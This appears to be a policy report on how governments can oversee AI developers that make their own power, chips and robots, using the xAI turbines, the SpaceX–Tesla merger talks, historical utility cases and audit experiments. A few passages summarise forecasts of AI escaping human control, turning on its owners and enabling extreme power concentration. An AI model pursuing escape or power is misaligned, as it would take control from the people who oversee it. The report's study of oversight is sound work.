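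Officials can still ask about supply relationships in a second request, but they first need a reason to open an investigation. The Justice Department now offers a "targeted" second request, which lawyers at Paul Weiss consider friendly to business, according to Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*. A narrower request saves everyone time, but it also means officials see fewer documents they hadn't thought to ask for.

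Federal law bars officials from publishing merger filings except in a court or agency proceeding, so the public usually sees them only if the government sues. Secrecy also has a justification beyond protecting the company. Xu and colleagues show that forcing a developer to publish more can backfire, because information that helps a rival may lead the developer to raise its fees. They point out that information given to a regulator in confidence needn't have that effect.

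The FTC can also demand information when no companies are merging. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions about their business and their relations with other companies. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, and a year later its staff published a report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then the press had reported that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic, but the contracts for these investments were mostly secret.

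The staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. To varying degrees, the cloud companies also received rights to influence the developers, access to their intellectual property, and figures on their finances and customers' use. Some agreements let engineers from one company work inside the other. The cloud companies were building competing models, so they could use what they learned against their partners. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, warned that such partnerships could also lock developers in and deprive start-ups of key inputs.

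The report gave outsiders details they couldn't have found on their own. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in large technology companies, soon cited it to argue that Microsoft could recover its investment through OpenAI's spending even after their exclusive arrangement had ended. But the FTC staff combined or anonymised much of the information to protect trade secrets, and they didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law. The companies' answers only went up to September 2024. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (August 2025), from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

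The FTC staff were also studying companies that had contracts with each other. If Google had developed Claude itself, the FTC could have ordered it to describe how its cloud and AI divisions worked together, but there might have been no agreement setting out each division's rights.

### Monitors inside the company

The government sometimes allows a merger on conditions and appoints someone to check that the company meets them. In a case much like the robot-joint example, the missile maker Northrop Grumman in 2018 bought Orbital ATK, which made solid rocket motors for Northrop and its rivals. The FTC required Northrop to keep selling motors to competing missile makers on fair terms and to keep their confidential information from its own missile teams. The Defense Department appointed a compliance officer to monitor this.

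Microsoft agreed to more intrusive oversight in 2002 to settle a case about its operating-system monopoly. A committee of three software experts could read Microsoft's source code, inspect its documents and interview its staff, and the consent decree didn't fully expire until 2011. Few AI regulators have access like that today. But the decree barred the committee members from testifying and kept their findings out of court, so officials enforcing it had to gather their own evidence.

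Such monitors can check only what the settlement covers. Microsoft's committee dealt with how the company treated other software makers, not whether Windows was safe to use in a hospital. A monitor at a robot company might read every delivery record to check whether rivals received robot joints on time, without ever reading an injury report.

### The company that builds instead of buying

Merger review starts when one company buys another, or buys enough of its shares or assets. A developer that builds its own plant doesn't have to file because it hasn't bought a competitor, supplier or customer. Amazon's purchase of the robot maker Kiva was far above the notification threshold, but Amazon didn't need to notify antitrust officials each time it built more robots. SpaceX doesn't need antitrust approval to build a chip factory either. Deals between companies that the same person already controls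 are also generally exempt from notification.

A developer that made its own parts could usually keep them all. US courts generally let companies choose whom they deal with, and make only narrow exceptions for monopolists. A company that grew by itself can therefore often legally refuse to supply competitors, even when the prospect of such a refusal might have blocked a merger. This makes sense, because few companies would build a factory if competitors could claim a share of its output. But it means that a developer can avoid merger review by building factories instead of buying suppliers, if it can wait for construction.

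Section 6(b) is the main way to fill this gap, because the FTC could use it to order a developer to describe its own plants. But the FTC has to choose to do so, and its last study of AI companies took a year. No law requires it to check on integrated developers regularly.

### Tesla and SpaceX

Tesla and SpaceX have shown in the past year that outsiders learn much more when companies deal with each other than when one company builds something. In March 2026 Tesla got government clearance to turn its investment in xAI into a small stake in SpaceX, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). FTC records dated 11 March listed Tesla as acquiring the shares from Musk and named other buyers, including Valor Equity Partners. That same month Musk announced Terafab, which could tie the two companies together far more closely. Because neither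 company was buying the other, the announcement alone gave merger officials nothing to review.

In October Musk said merging the companies was "a good idea", and both boards formed special committees. Tesla described its committee's task as "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. Musk couldn't take part in the talks because of his conflict of interest.

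A former Justice Department official told Gold that the antitrust risk of a SpaceX-Tesla merger was real, although officials tend to see vertical mergers as good for competition (*SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*, 2026). According to the summary in 新浪财经's *美媒：SpaceX与特斯拉的合并或面临反垄断审查* (2026), the official gave the example that only Tesla's cars might be able to use SpaceX's Starlink satellite network, which could hurt other makers of electric or self-driving cars.

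The worry that SpaceX would refuse to connect rivals' cars to Starlink to help Tesla seems fairly weak today, because most drivers can use a mobile network. Suppose SpaceX would earn $1,000 from connecting a rival's car over its lifetime, and Tesla earns $5,000 on each car it sells. To break even, Tesla would have to gain one sale for every five connections SpaceX refused. If only one buyer in 50 changed their mind for lack of Starlink, refusing 50 connections would cost SpaceX $50,000 and bring Tesla $5,000 at most. The risk would grow if robotaxis came to depend on satellites in places without mobile coverage.

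It was also unclear who would have investigated. Musk spent hundreds of millions of dollars supporting Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections, according to 金融界's *德州候任总检察长称将严格审查特斯拉与SpaceX的潜在合并交易* (2026). 新浪财经 noted doubts about whether US enforcers would want a confrontation. A Supreme Court decision left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

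State and foreign officials might have been more willing. Nathan Johnson, a Democrat who had just won the election for Texas attorney general, promised close scrutiny of any such merger. *Texas' Next Attorney General Vows "Tremendous Scrutiny" of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger* (Ehsan, 2026) pointed to a 1983 state law that could let Johnson slow a deal. Unless the companies agreed to share their merger filings, he would have had to collect much of the evidence independently, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1985 that the FTC couldn't give such filings to an earlier Texas attorney general. *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* (Dina, 2026) reported that the merger also faced review in the EU and China. SpaceX is a major Pentagon contractor and Tesla has a huge factory in Shanghai, so governments had reasons unrelated to car prices to look closely.

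On 7 December 2026 SpaceX and Tesla said their merger talks had ended because they couldn't agree on price and other terms, so none of these reviews decided the outcome. SpaceX was worth about $1.79 trillion and Tesla $1.62 trillion. Berkowitz (2026) cautions in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms* that the announcement could still be a negotiating move, and one analyst thought a deal might yet happen.

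Tesla and SpaceX still do a great deal of business together. Tesla sold SpaceX $626 million of Megapack batteries in the first nine months of 2026, including $221 million in the third quarter, according to TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026). The companies are still working on Terafab. Outsiders can see the battery sales in Tesla's quarterly report, but a merger would have hidden them.

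But outsiders also lost a source of information when the merger failed. To ask shareholders for their votes, the companies would have had to publish a long document on the reasons for the deal, the negotiations and the risks. Terafab can go ahead without publishing anything comparable.

### Railroads, telephones and electricity

Structural separation would go further than merger review, because it would stop a company from owning both stages however it got them. US officials have tried this, or something close to it, in several older industries. In each case below, they did so partly to let regulators see actual costs.

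In 1906 Congress banned railroads from carrying goods they had produced or owned, except timber and supplies for their own use. Some railroads owned coal mines and competed with independent mines that had to ship on the same tracks. Every shipper was supposed to pay the published freight rate, but the rate meant little when a railroad was paying itself. The Supreme Court had just decided a case in which the Chesapeake and Ohio sold coal so cheaply that, after other costs, only about 28 cents a ton was left for a journey with a published rate of $1.45. The ban's main aim was to protect independent mines, in part by making sure that freight had a real price.

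The ban achieved less than its supporters had hoped. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, as long as the two were genuinely separate businesses. Railroads moved their mines into subsidiaries, and the government spent another decade in court arguing that some of these were shams. The same 1906 law also let federal regulators prescribe how railroads kept their accounts and inspect those accounts at any time, which was probably more useful than the ban for finding out costs.

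In 1949 the Justice Department sued to split Western Electric off from AT&T, but the case ended without a separation. AT&T bought nearly all its equipment from Western Electric, which was its subsidiary. In most states, regulators let a telephone company earn a fair return on what it had invested, so a high price for a switchboard could justify higher telephone bills. The department argued that the lack of competition to supply equipment was undermining the regulation of telephone rates.

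Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most unregulated businesses. Western Electric had to keep accounts that gave a valid basis for working out its equipment costs. This made costs easier to check, but regulators still had no competing supplier's prices to compare them with. AT&T also had to license its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation in other industries but not in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out competing equipment makers. The government sued again in 1974, which led to AT&T's break-up ten years later.

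The 1935 Public Utility Holding Company Act was most clearly meant to make costs visible. By the early 1930s, eight holding companies controlled nearly three quarters of the investor-owned electricity business. They sold engineering, construction and management to their own local utilities, often at inflated prices, and customers paid for these through their electricity bills. A state regulator could question the local utility but usually couldn't see the books of a parent company in another state. Congress listed "an absence of arm's-length bargaining" among the abuses it wanted to end.

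The Act required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, generally limited them to a single connected system, and barred their service companies from charging the utilities more than cost. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18 in about 20 years. This reorganisation was more thorough than either of the others, but it wasn't a full vertical separation, because utilities could keep their power plants and power lines together. Congress repealed the Act in 2005, partly because it discouraged investment. The law that replaced it still gives federal and state regulators access to holding companies' books.

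These examples support separation less strongly than they might seem to. Regulators got some of what they wanted from accounting rules, which don't require anyone to sell a factory. They also wanted to know costs, because they set prices, whereas someone overseeing a robot plant needs to know which model is running and how often it fails. No uniform system of accounts would show that. A separate owner would at least need a contract for the model and would have reason to complain about problems with it. But as the railroads' subsidiaries show, a developer could put its factory in a company with a different name and the same management, and outsiders would learn very little from the contract between them.

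### Could more competition make AI less safe?

Antitrust officials generally assume that more competition is better. Some people who worry about advanced AI think the opposite, because a developer that fears losing a race may skip safety tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race in which several teams try to build a powerful AI first, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can raise the chance of disaster, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Disaster also becomes more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities. More transparency could therefore increase the danger, although a regulator could learn about an AI system's dangers without telling competitors how capable it is.

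There is some evidence that competition can weaken safeguards. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and garages with more competitors nearby passed them at considerably higher rates. These garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. AI developers that choose and pay their own outside testers could put the same pressure on them.

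Competition law can also hinder cooperation on safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The engineers said that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that antitrust law does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful. AI developers that agreed among themselves to delay a powerful model could face a similar lawsuit. A single dominant developer could delay its model without needing an agreement, but if it chose not to, no rival would be able to offer customers something safer.

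For vertical mergers, the conflict depends on what the supplier makes. If officials stop a developer from buying a robot factory, the number of frontier developers stays the same, so the race to train better models needn't speed up. Robot makers might compete harder and cut corners on their machines, but safety inspectors already know that problem.

Chips and computing are different because a company that can't get them can't train a frontier model. If SpaceX ended Anthropic's contract to help Grok, an antitrust lawyer would see a possible case of foreclosure. Someone who mainly feared a race might be glad that one competitor had slowed down, if they thought the others were careful. An order to supply every developer on equal terms would protect competition but could also put more companies in the race. The test in US merger law is whether a deal may substantially lessen competition, so officials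 would need another law to weigh the danger of a race.

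## Can governments still enforce rules against a company that supplies itself?

By October 2025 outsiders had counted the turbines xAI was running in Southaven. A year later the company was still running turbines there without the permits that the NAACP says it needed. Outsiders knew where the plant was and roughly how much it could pollute, but they still needed someone who could make the company stop.

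Governments and the public have six main ways to influence a company, apart from breaking it up, which US officials rarely manage to do. The table shows how each might change if a developer made its own power and parts and replaced workers with robots.

| Lever | How it puts pressure on a company | What changes if the company supplies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Breaking the rule costs more than it earns | Weaker if the company keeps all the profit from starting early |
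| Injunction | A court orders the company to stop | The plant is easy to find, but more may depend on it |
| Permit | The company can't legally start without one | Usually stronger, because plants need more permits than software |
| Supplier cut-off | The company runs out of power, chips or computing | Weaker for anything the company makes itself |
| Procurement | The company loses government contracts | Weaker if the government has no other supplier |
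| Worker refusal | The work stops | Weaker as robots and AI replace workers |

Cutting off a company's suppliers can be very effective while it lasts. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from using American technology to make chips for Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, and Huawei's phone sales fell sharply. By 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in a Chinese factory, so the ban had become somewhat less effective.

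Workers can also stop projects that no law forbids. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for AI that analysed drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. If AI models had been able to do those employees' jobs, Google could have ignored the protest more easily.

### When does a fine deter?

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that we can think of breaking the law as a gamble. A fine deters a company that cares only about money when

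p × F > G,

where p is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains from the violation. If skipping a permit saves $10 million and the chance of punishment is one in four, the fine has to exceed $40 million.

The Clean Air Act allows penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines in the NAACP's original complaint as a separate violation every day for a year, the maximum would be

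27 × 365 × $124,426 ≈ $1.2 billion.

This figure is an upper bound. According to *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026), the complaint concerns turbines that xAI allegedly installed and ran between August and December 2025, so they weren't all there from the start. A court could also count the whole plant as one violation a day, which would reduce the maximum for a year to about $45 million, and judges can impose less than the maximum.

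Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month roughly indicates how much opening a data centre early is worth. The contract covers computing at both Colossus sites, according to SpaceX's filing, as quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its amended prospectus, reports that its AI computers drew about one gigawatt in March 2026, and the 27 turbines could supply about half of that. If half the rented computing had needed the turbines, each month of earlier opening would have been worth $625 million in rent. Two months of that rent would have covered the maximum fine for a year. If the court counted only one violation a day, a little over two days of that rent would have been enough.

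This is not an estimate of what xAI gained, because rent is revenue, not profit, and Anthropic only began paying in May 2026. But a developer that has already bought its chips loses money while they sit idle without power, so much of the extra rent could be profit.

A developer that owns its power plant gains more from starting it early than an independent power company would. If an independent company had run the same turbines and sold the electricity for $60 a megawatt-hour, it would have taken in about $710,000 a day at full output, much less than the maximum fine of $3.4 million a day for 27 violations. The same electricity could help xAI earn $20 million a day in rent, about six times that fine. An independent company could charge an impatient developer more than $60, but the two would then share the gain, which an integrated developer keeps for itself.

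xAI may never have made such a calculation, since Mississippi's regulator had told it that it didn't need a permit. But the lawsuit doesn't seem to have put it off gas turbines. About a month after the NAACP sued, SpaceX disclosed plans to spend nearly $3 billion on them, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*. Some of that may be for turbines with permits.

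When judges set a Clean Air Act penalty, they must consider how much the violator gained, but they can't exceed the daily maximum. That makes an injunction a bigger threat, because it stops the company from gaining anything more. But judges usually weigh the harm an injunction would do to others, so it mattered that xAI and the Justice Department tied the turbines to the military's use of Grok.

### More permits to refuse, more assets to freeze

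A developer that moves into physical production needs many permissions that a software company doesn't. SpaceX told investors that it can't launch rockets without licences from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and generally can't sell satellite internet in a country without that country's approval. Several Starship test flights, including the twelfth, went wrong, and each time SpaceX couldn't fly the rocket again until the FAA was satisfied that the problem didn't endanger the public. An FAA refusal can delay everything that depends on the rocket, so it may cost SpaceX far more than a fine would.

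A larger company also has more assets that a government can seize. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's money in the country over alleged violations by the social network X. Starlink's owner, SpaceX, didn't own X at the time, but Elon Musk controlled both companies. X later met the court's demands, but the court had also blocked X throughout Brazil, so we can't tell how much the freeze contributed.

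X now belongs to SpaceX, which would make it easier for a court to justify a similar freeze. SpaceX warned investors that its assets could be frozen again, in Brazil or elsewhere, and that it might never recover them. SpaceX can fairly complain that this lets a government punish one business for what another did. But a government has more ways to enforce a rule against a company's AI when the company also operates satellites and has customers and bank accounts in its territory.

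### When the government needs the company

Federal agencies provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, or roughly $3.7 billion. Ending those contracts would hurt SpaceX, but it might hurt the government more.

In 2025 the Trump administration looked into cancelling the government's contracts with Elon Musk's companies, for political reasons. President Trump suggested doing so on 5 June, during a public quarrel with Musk. Musk threatened to curtail some of SpaceX's most important government work but later backed down, according to The War Zone's *This Is How The U.S. National Security Apparatus Is Dependent On SpaceX* (2025).

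The White House then told the Defense Department and NASA to collect details of SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion in total (Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*). Agencies had to fill in "scorecards" on whether a competitor could do each job for less, according to Tesla North's *Trump Wanted to Cut SpaceX Contracts, But Most Were Too ‘Vital’* (2025). Officials concluded that most of the contracts were too important to cut (Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025)). For example, SpaceX's Dragon was the only US spacecraft that could carry astronauts to and from the International Space Station, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter to the Secretary of State.

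Although the review wasn't about safety rules, an official who wanted to bar SpaceX from federal work over a violation would have to ask the same questions about each contract, and would probably get similar answers. Musk's retreat suggests that SpaceX needs the government too. The government also depends on SpaceX mainly because the company lacks competitors, not because it is vertically integrated. If several companies could fly astronauts, it would matter much less that SpaceX builds its own rockets.

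Ukraine's army has depended on SpaceX even more directly, using Starlink for battlefield communications since 2022. Musk said in 2023 that SpaceX had refused an emergency request to extend the service to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for an attack on Russia's fleet. One can reasonably argue that a private company shouldn't have to take part in an attack, and we know of no rule that SpaceX broke by refusing. But a government would normally make this kind of decision.

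In May 2024 Senator Warren urged the Defense Department to hold SpaceX accountable after reports that Russian forces were using Starlink terminals (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The department could investigate, but it couldn't credibly threaten to cancel a service that Ukraine needed. Governments can pay for alternatives, and Semafor reported that Musk's unpredictability had led other countries to look for some, but a new satellite network takes years to build.

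### Robot factories that build robot factories

SpaceX still needs suppliers, workers and customers, and each has some influence over it. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar forecast a future in which the owner of enough robots might need hardly any suppliers, workers or customers. Davidson and Hadshar are researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They call their forecast a rough research note and express limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

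Their forecast has three stages, which start after AI has become better than people at most mental work.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches them through cameras and microphones, gives them advice as they work and reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive, that better-run organisations would triple output, and that people leaving office jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold.

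Robots then gradually replace the workers. A group of factories makes all the parts and machines needed for more factories and robots, so production can keep growing without more people and without any single robot having to copy itself. The final stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things even faster because small objects generally take less time to make.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots could at first double in number about once a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. They reach this figure in two ways. First, buildings and equipment in US manufacturing are worth about twice what the sector produces in a year, so factories that made only more factories could double in about two years. Superhuman management might halve that. Second, a $100,000 humanoid that worked day and night, twice as well as an average labourer, would do about $240,000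 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Building new factories stretches this to one or two years, and savings on human staff bring it back to a year or less. An appendix gives a looser estimate of "a few years".

Growth would then speed up, because robots should get cheaper as companies make more of them. Based on the record of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doublings take a year each and the growth rate doubles after every three, there would be 512 times as many robots after just over five years. If the first doublings take two years each and the growth rate doubles after every five, this would take 14 years. They argue that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats can.

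The forecast assumes that AI will control robots as well as people control their own bodies, that people will choose not to stop the expansion, and that raw materials won't run short. Davidson and Hadshar defend the last assumption by pointing out that industries have got around past shortages, but they admit that one slow-improving type of machine could delay all the others. The starting point is also a long way off, as Tesla's slow early progress with Optimus shows.

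Davidson and Hadshar write mainly about countries and about AI escaping human control, but a company that owned every stage of production could grow in the same way. Courts would have trouble keeping up, because a company whose factories doubled every year would be eight times as large by the end of a three-year case. Even without robots, xAI's temporary power plant grew from 27 turbines to 69 within months of the NAACP's lawsuit.

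### What if nobody has to cooperate?

Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if AI and robots did all the work. Large projects have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders therefore have to persuade those people that the work is at least acceptable.

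Governments' incentives might also change. They now have a financial reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes. If a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, officials would have more reason to please those companies. In an extreme case, a company could outgrow everyone else for long enough to become richer than the rest of the world combined, though no company today earns even 1% of the world's income.

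This is a forecast too, and Hadshar doesn't think it is inevitable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that if AI stopped improving now, she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration of power. She also writes that power might stay spread out because AI may turn out less capable than expected, competitors may catch up, and people who already have power will try hard to keep it. Someone planning to seize power might also hesitate to rely on an AI that could turn against them.

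Workers could gain influence before they lose it, because the first stage of the industrial explosion would need a lot of manual labor. A strike during that stage could seriously harm an AI company.

Hadshar warns that attempts to prevent concentration of power could backfire. Giving the government more control over AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to seize power but could make it easier for officials to do so. This complicates the case for stronger enforcement. A president who could close any AI company's factories at will might use that power against a political opponent, and the quarrel over SpaceX's contracts shows this worry is realistic.

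### Land, chips and local votes

A company that made everything it needed would still have factories in some country, and that country's government could cut off access to them, arrest their managers or seize them. The owner couldn't quickly move them abroad. The government could shut down a seized chip plant fairly easily, though it would find it very difficult to run the plant without its engineers. Enforcement depends on police and soldiers obeying the government, which is one reason Hadshar worries about AI in the armed forces.

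SpaceX's planned orbital data centres would be harder to seize. But SpaceX acknowledges that satellites wear out sooner than the computers they carry, so it would have to keep launching replacements. Without FAA launch licences, the data centres would gradually shrink.

Chipmaking is a more immediate limit on self-sufficiency. A reader replying to *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought's podcast about the industrial explosion, argued that tooling and supply chains have always held manufacturing back more than design. SpaceX, for example, still buys its AI chips one order at a time from suppliers that depend on a few factories. It told investors that Terafab might fail, leaving it without enough chips for its orbital plans. Even a successful Terafab would need ASML's lithography machines.

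Governments could still cut off a developer's supply of new chips, but not easily. Because ASML and TSMC are foreign companies, the US government would need either their governments' help or its own export rules. A cut-off also wouldn't affect chips the developer already had, so it would slow the company down over several years but wouldn't stop a dangerous use of AI next week.

Communities can also refuse to have a plant at all. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio held 21 of the votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Stanciuc counts ten states with votes, while Ruddock (2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*) counts thirteen. Citizens, rather than officials, started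 more than half of the measures (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

Some of the measures were strict. Ten Ohio cities and villages changed their charters to restrict very large data centres, and Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

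These results suggest that wealth does not yet let AI companies override voters. According to Ruddock, a network of political groups funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on the elections and achieved little. At the state level, Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after calling for a pause on new data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

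But the votes were about data centres, and people may feel differently about factories that offer more jobs. Texas gave Terafab a grant, and a pause on data centres wouldn't necessarily apply to a chip factory. A company that loses a vote in Ohio can look for land in another state or country. Mahoney traces much of the opposition to Memphis, where residents objected to pollution and a lack of public oversight, not to what Grok was doing. A town can vote to refuse a plant, but that vote can't set rules for a model running somewhere else.

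Governments also have more leverage before a plant is built than after it opens. Before construction, a company needs the town's permission, and the town can refuse or demand something in return. Once the plant is running, closing it means losing jobs and tax revenue, and may disrupt customers far away. Piqua's residents voted while Meta's data centre was still a plan, whereas in Southaven, xAI had installed 27 turbines before the state held a public hearing.

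## Which forms of oversight would still work under integration?

The best time to decide what outsiders can check at a plant is before it opens. Governments could choose from at least six oversight designs, none of which depends on the company selling its AI to others. The designs differ in cost and in whether they help outsiders monitor deployment, detect misuse or enforce rules.

### Duties that start when the company uses the model

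A legislature could impose duties on developers once they start using a model, or once it becomes capable of something dangerous, instead of waiting until they sell it. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act do this in part, and US law has done it for other dangerous products for decades. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviews these laws for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

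A US laboratory must register with the federal health department before it possesses Ebola virus, regardless of how it plans to use the virus. It must submit security, biosafety and emergency plans, and the Attorney General assesses the security risk. Similarly, a pesticide maker needs an EPA permit to test a new product before selling it, and the agency can refuse the permit if the safety data are insufficient.

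The EPA's rule for new chemicals is the best model for overseeing a factory. A company can make a small quantity solely for research without notifying the agency, as long as it assesses the health risks and warns anyone who may come into contact with the substance. It must notify the agency if it makes more than the research needs or uses any of it for another commercial purpose. Under a similar rule for AI, running a robot in a fenced test cell would count as research, but using one to make goods for sale would not, even if the work also produced training data.

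Requiring companies to report where their models run gives a regulator that information and a rule to enforce. It is less useful for detecting misuse, because the companies fill in the forms. The paperwork would be a small burden for a working production line but could be a serious one if it covered every experiment. To cover small robot models that fall below a computing threshold, lawmakers could apply the duty to any learning system that moves something heavy enough to injure a person.

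### Inspectors who work at the plant

A US nuclear plant can't operate without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and at least two NRC inspectors work there permanently. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on NRC Resident Inspectors Program*, these resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the company has fixed earlier problems. Employees can bring safety concerns to them directly. The programme started in 1978.

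At a robot plant, resident inspectors could watch the company install an update, compare the model on the line with the one the company had registered, and ask technicians what had changed. If the plant also needed a licence, the regulator could suspend that licence. This is the only one of the six designs that would help with all three tasks. A licence could require the company to admit inspectors without a warrant, but the company might challenge that condition in court.

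Stationing resident inspectors at developers' plants would mainly require skilled people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has about 150 resident inspectors for the whole country. If frontier developers owned 30 large plants, placing two inspectors at each would take 60 people, about a tenth of the number of federal workplace safety inspectors in 2025. But these 60 would have to understand both machinery and AI models, and the companies they inspected could offer them far more money. An AI regulator could recruit some of its inspectors straight out of college and train them itself, as the NRC does.

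Inspectors who work in a company's building for years may also start to see things the company's way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore discourages its inspectors from socialising with plant employees, makes them disclose earlier relationships, and moves them on after seven years at most. It has raised that limit to ten years at nuclear fuel plants, perhaps because expertise is hard to replace.

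Politicians can weaken such a system too. On 25 March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted for changes that, with earlier and proposed ones, would cut its baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. It kept the two resident inspectors at each plant. The commission argued that the plants' safety had improved and that some inspections rarely found anything. Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency*, quotes an NRC employee who said that inspectors had found significant problems the plants themselves had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the commission, pointed to Japan's Fukushima plant, where the regulator had let the operator inspect itself before the 2011 disaster. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that by 2028 US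 nuclear plants will also run their own security drills while the NRC observes.

We don't know of an experiment that isolates the effect of resident inspectors. US nuclear plants have a good safety record, but better equipment and the companies' fear of an accident probably explain part of it.

### Who should pay the auditor?

Governments that can't hire enough inspectors often rely on private auditors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each frontier developer "engage at least one qualified independent evaluator" to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. An experiment in India gives good reason to worry about letting developers hire their own evaluators.

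The state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. They need a certificate, can't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and can lose the certificate for a false report. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, and could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. That was less than an honest audit cost, so some auditors probably took no readings.

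In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test an alternative at 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, with a flat fee high enough to cover real measurements. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year the more accurate auditors earned more.

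At the factories that still hired their own auditors, 29% of readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. The new system made such false passes 80% less likely. The difference was especially large for particulates, tiny particles that people breathe in. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% did. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better people.

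The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mainly because the dirtiest factories released less water pollution. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of rarely threatening to close a factory or cut off its power unless pollution was far above the limit. Honest audits seem to have worked where factories expected someone to act on them.

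The new system cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. They changed several things at once, so they can't say which mattered most. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors and colleges might have started to collude if it had run longer.

This is strong evidence against letting a developer choose and pay its own auditor. Licensing auditors wouldn't solve the problem, since Gujarat's auditors were already certified. Anthropic also wants governments and industry to ensure evaluators are funded. That money could form a central fund like Gujarat's, but someone other than the developer would have to assign the evaluators.

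Audits of AI are harder to check than pollution readings. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney later, but two experts may disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe. At a robot plant, auditors could focus on facts that others can recheck, such as how far an arm travels after a stop command and which model version controls it.

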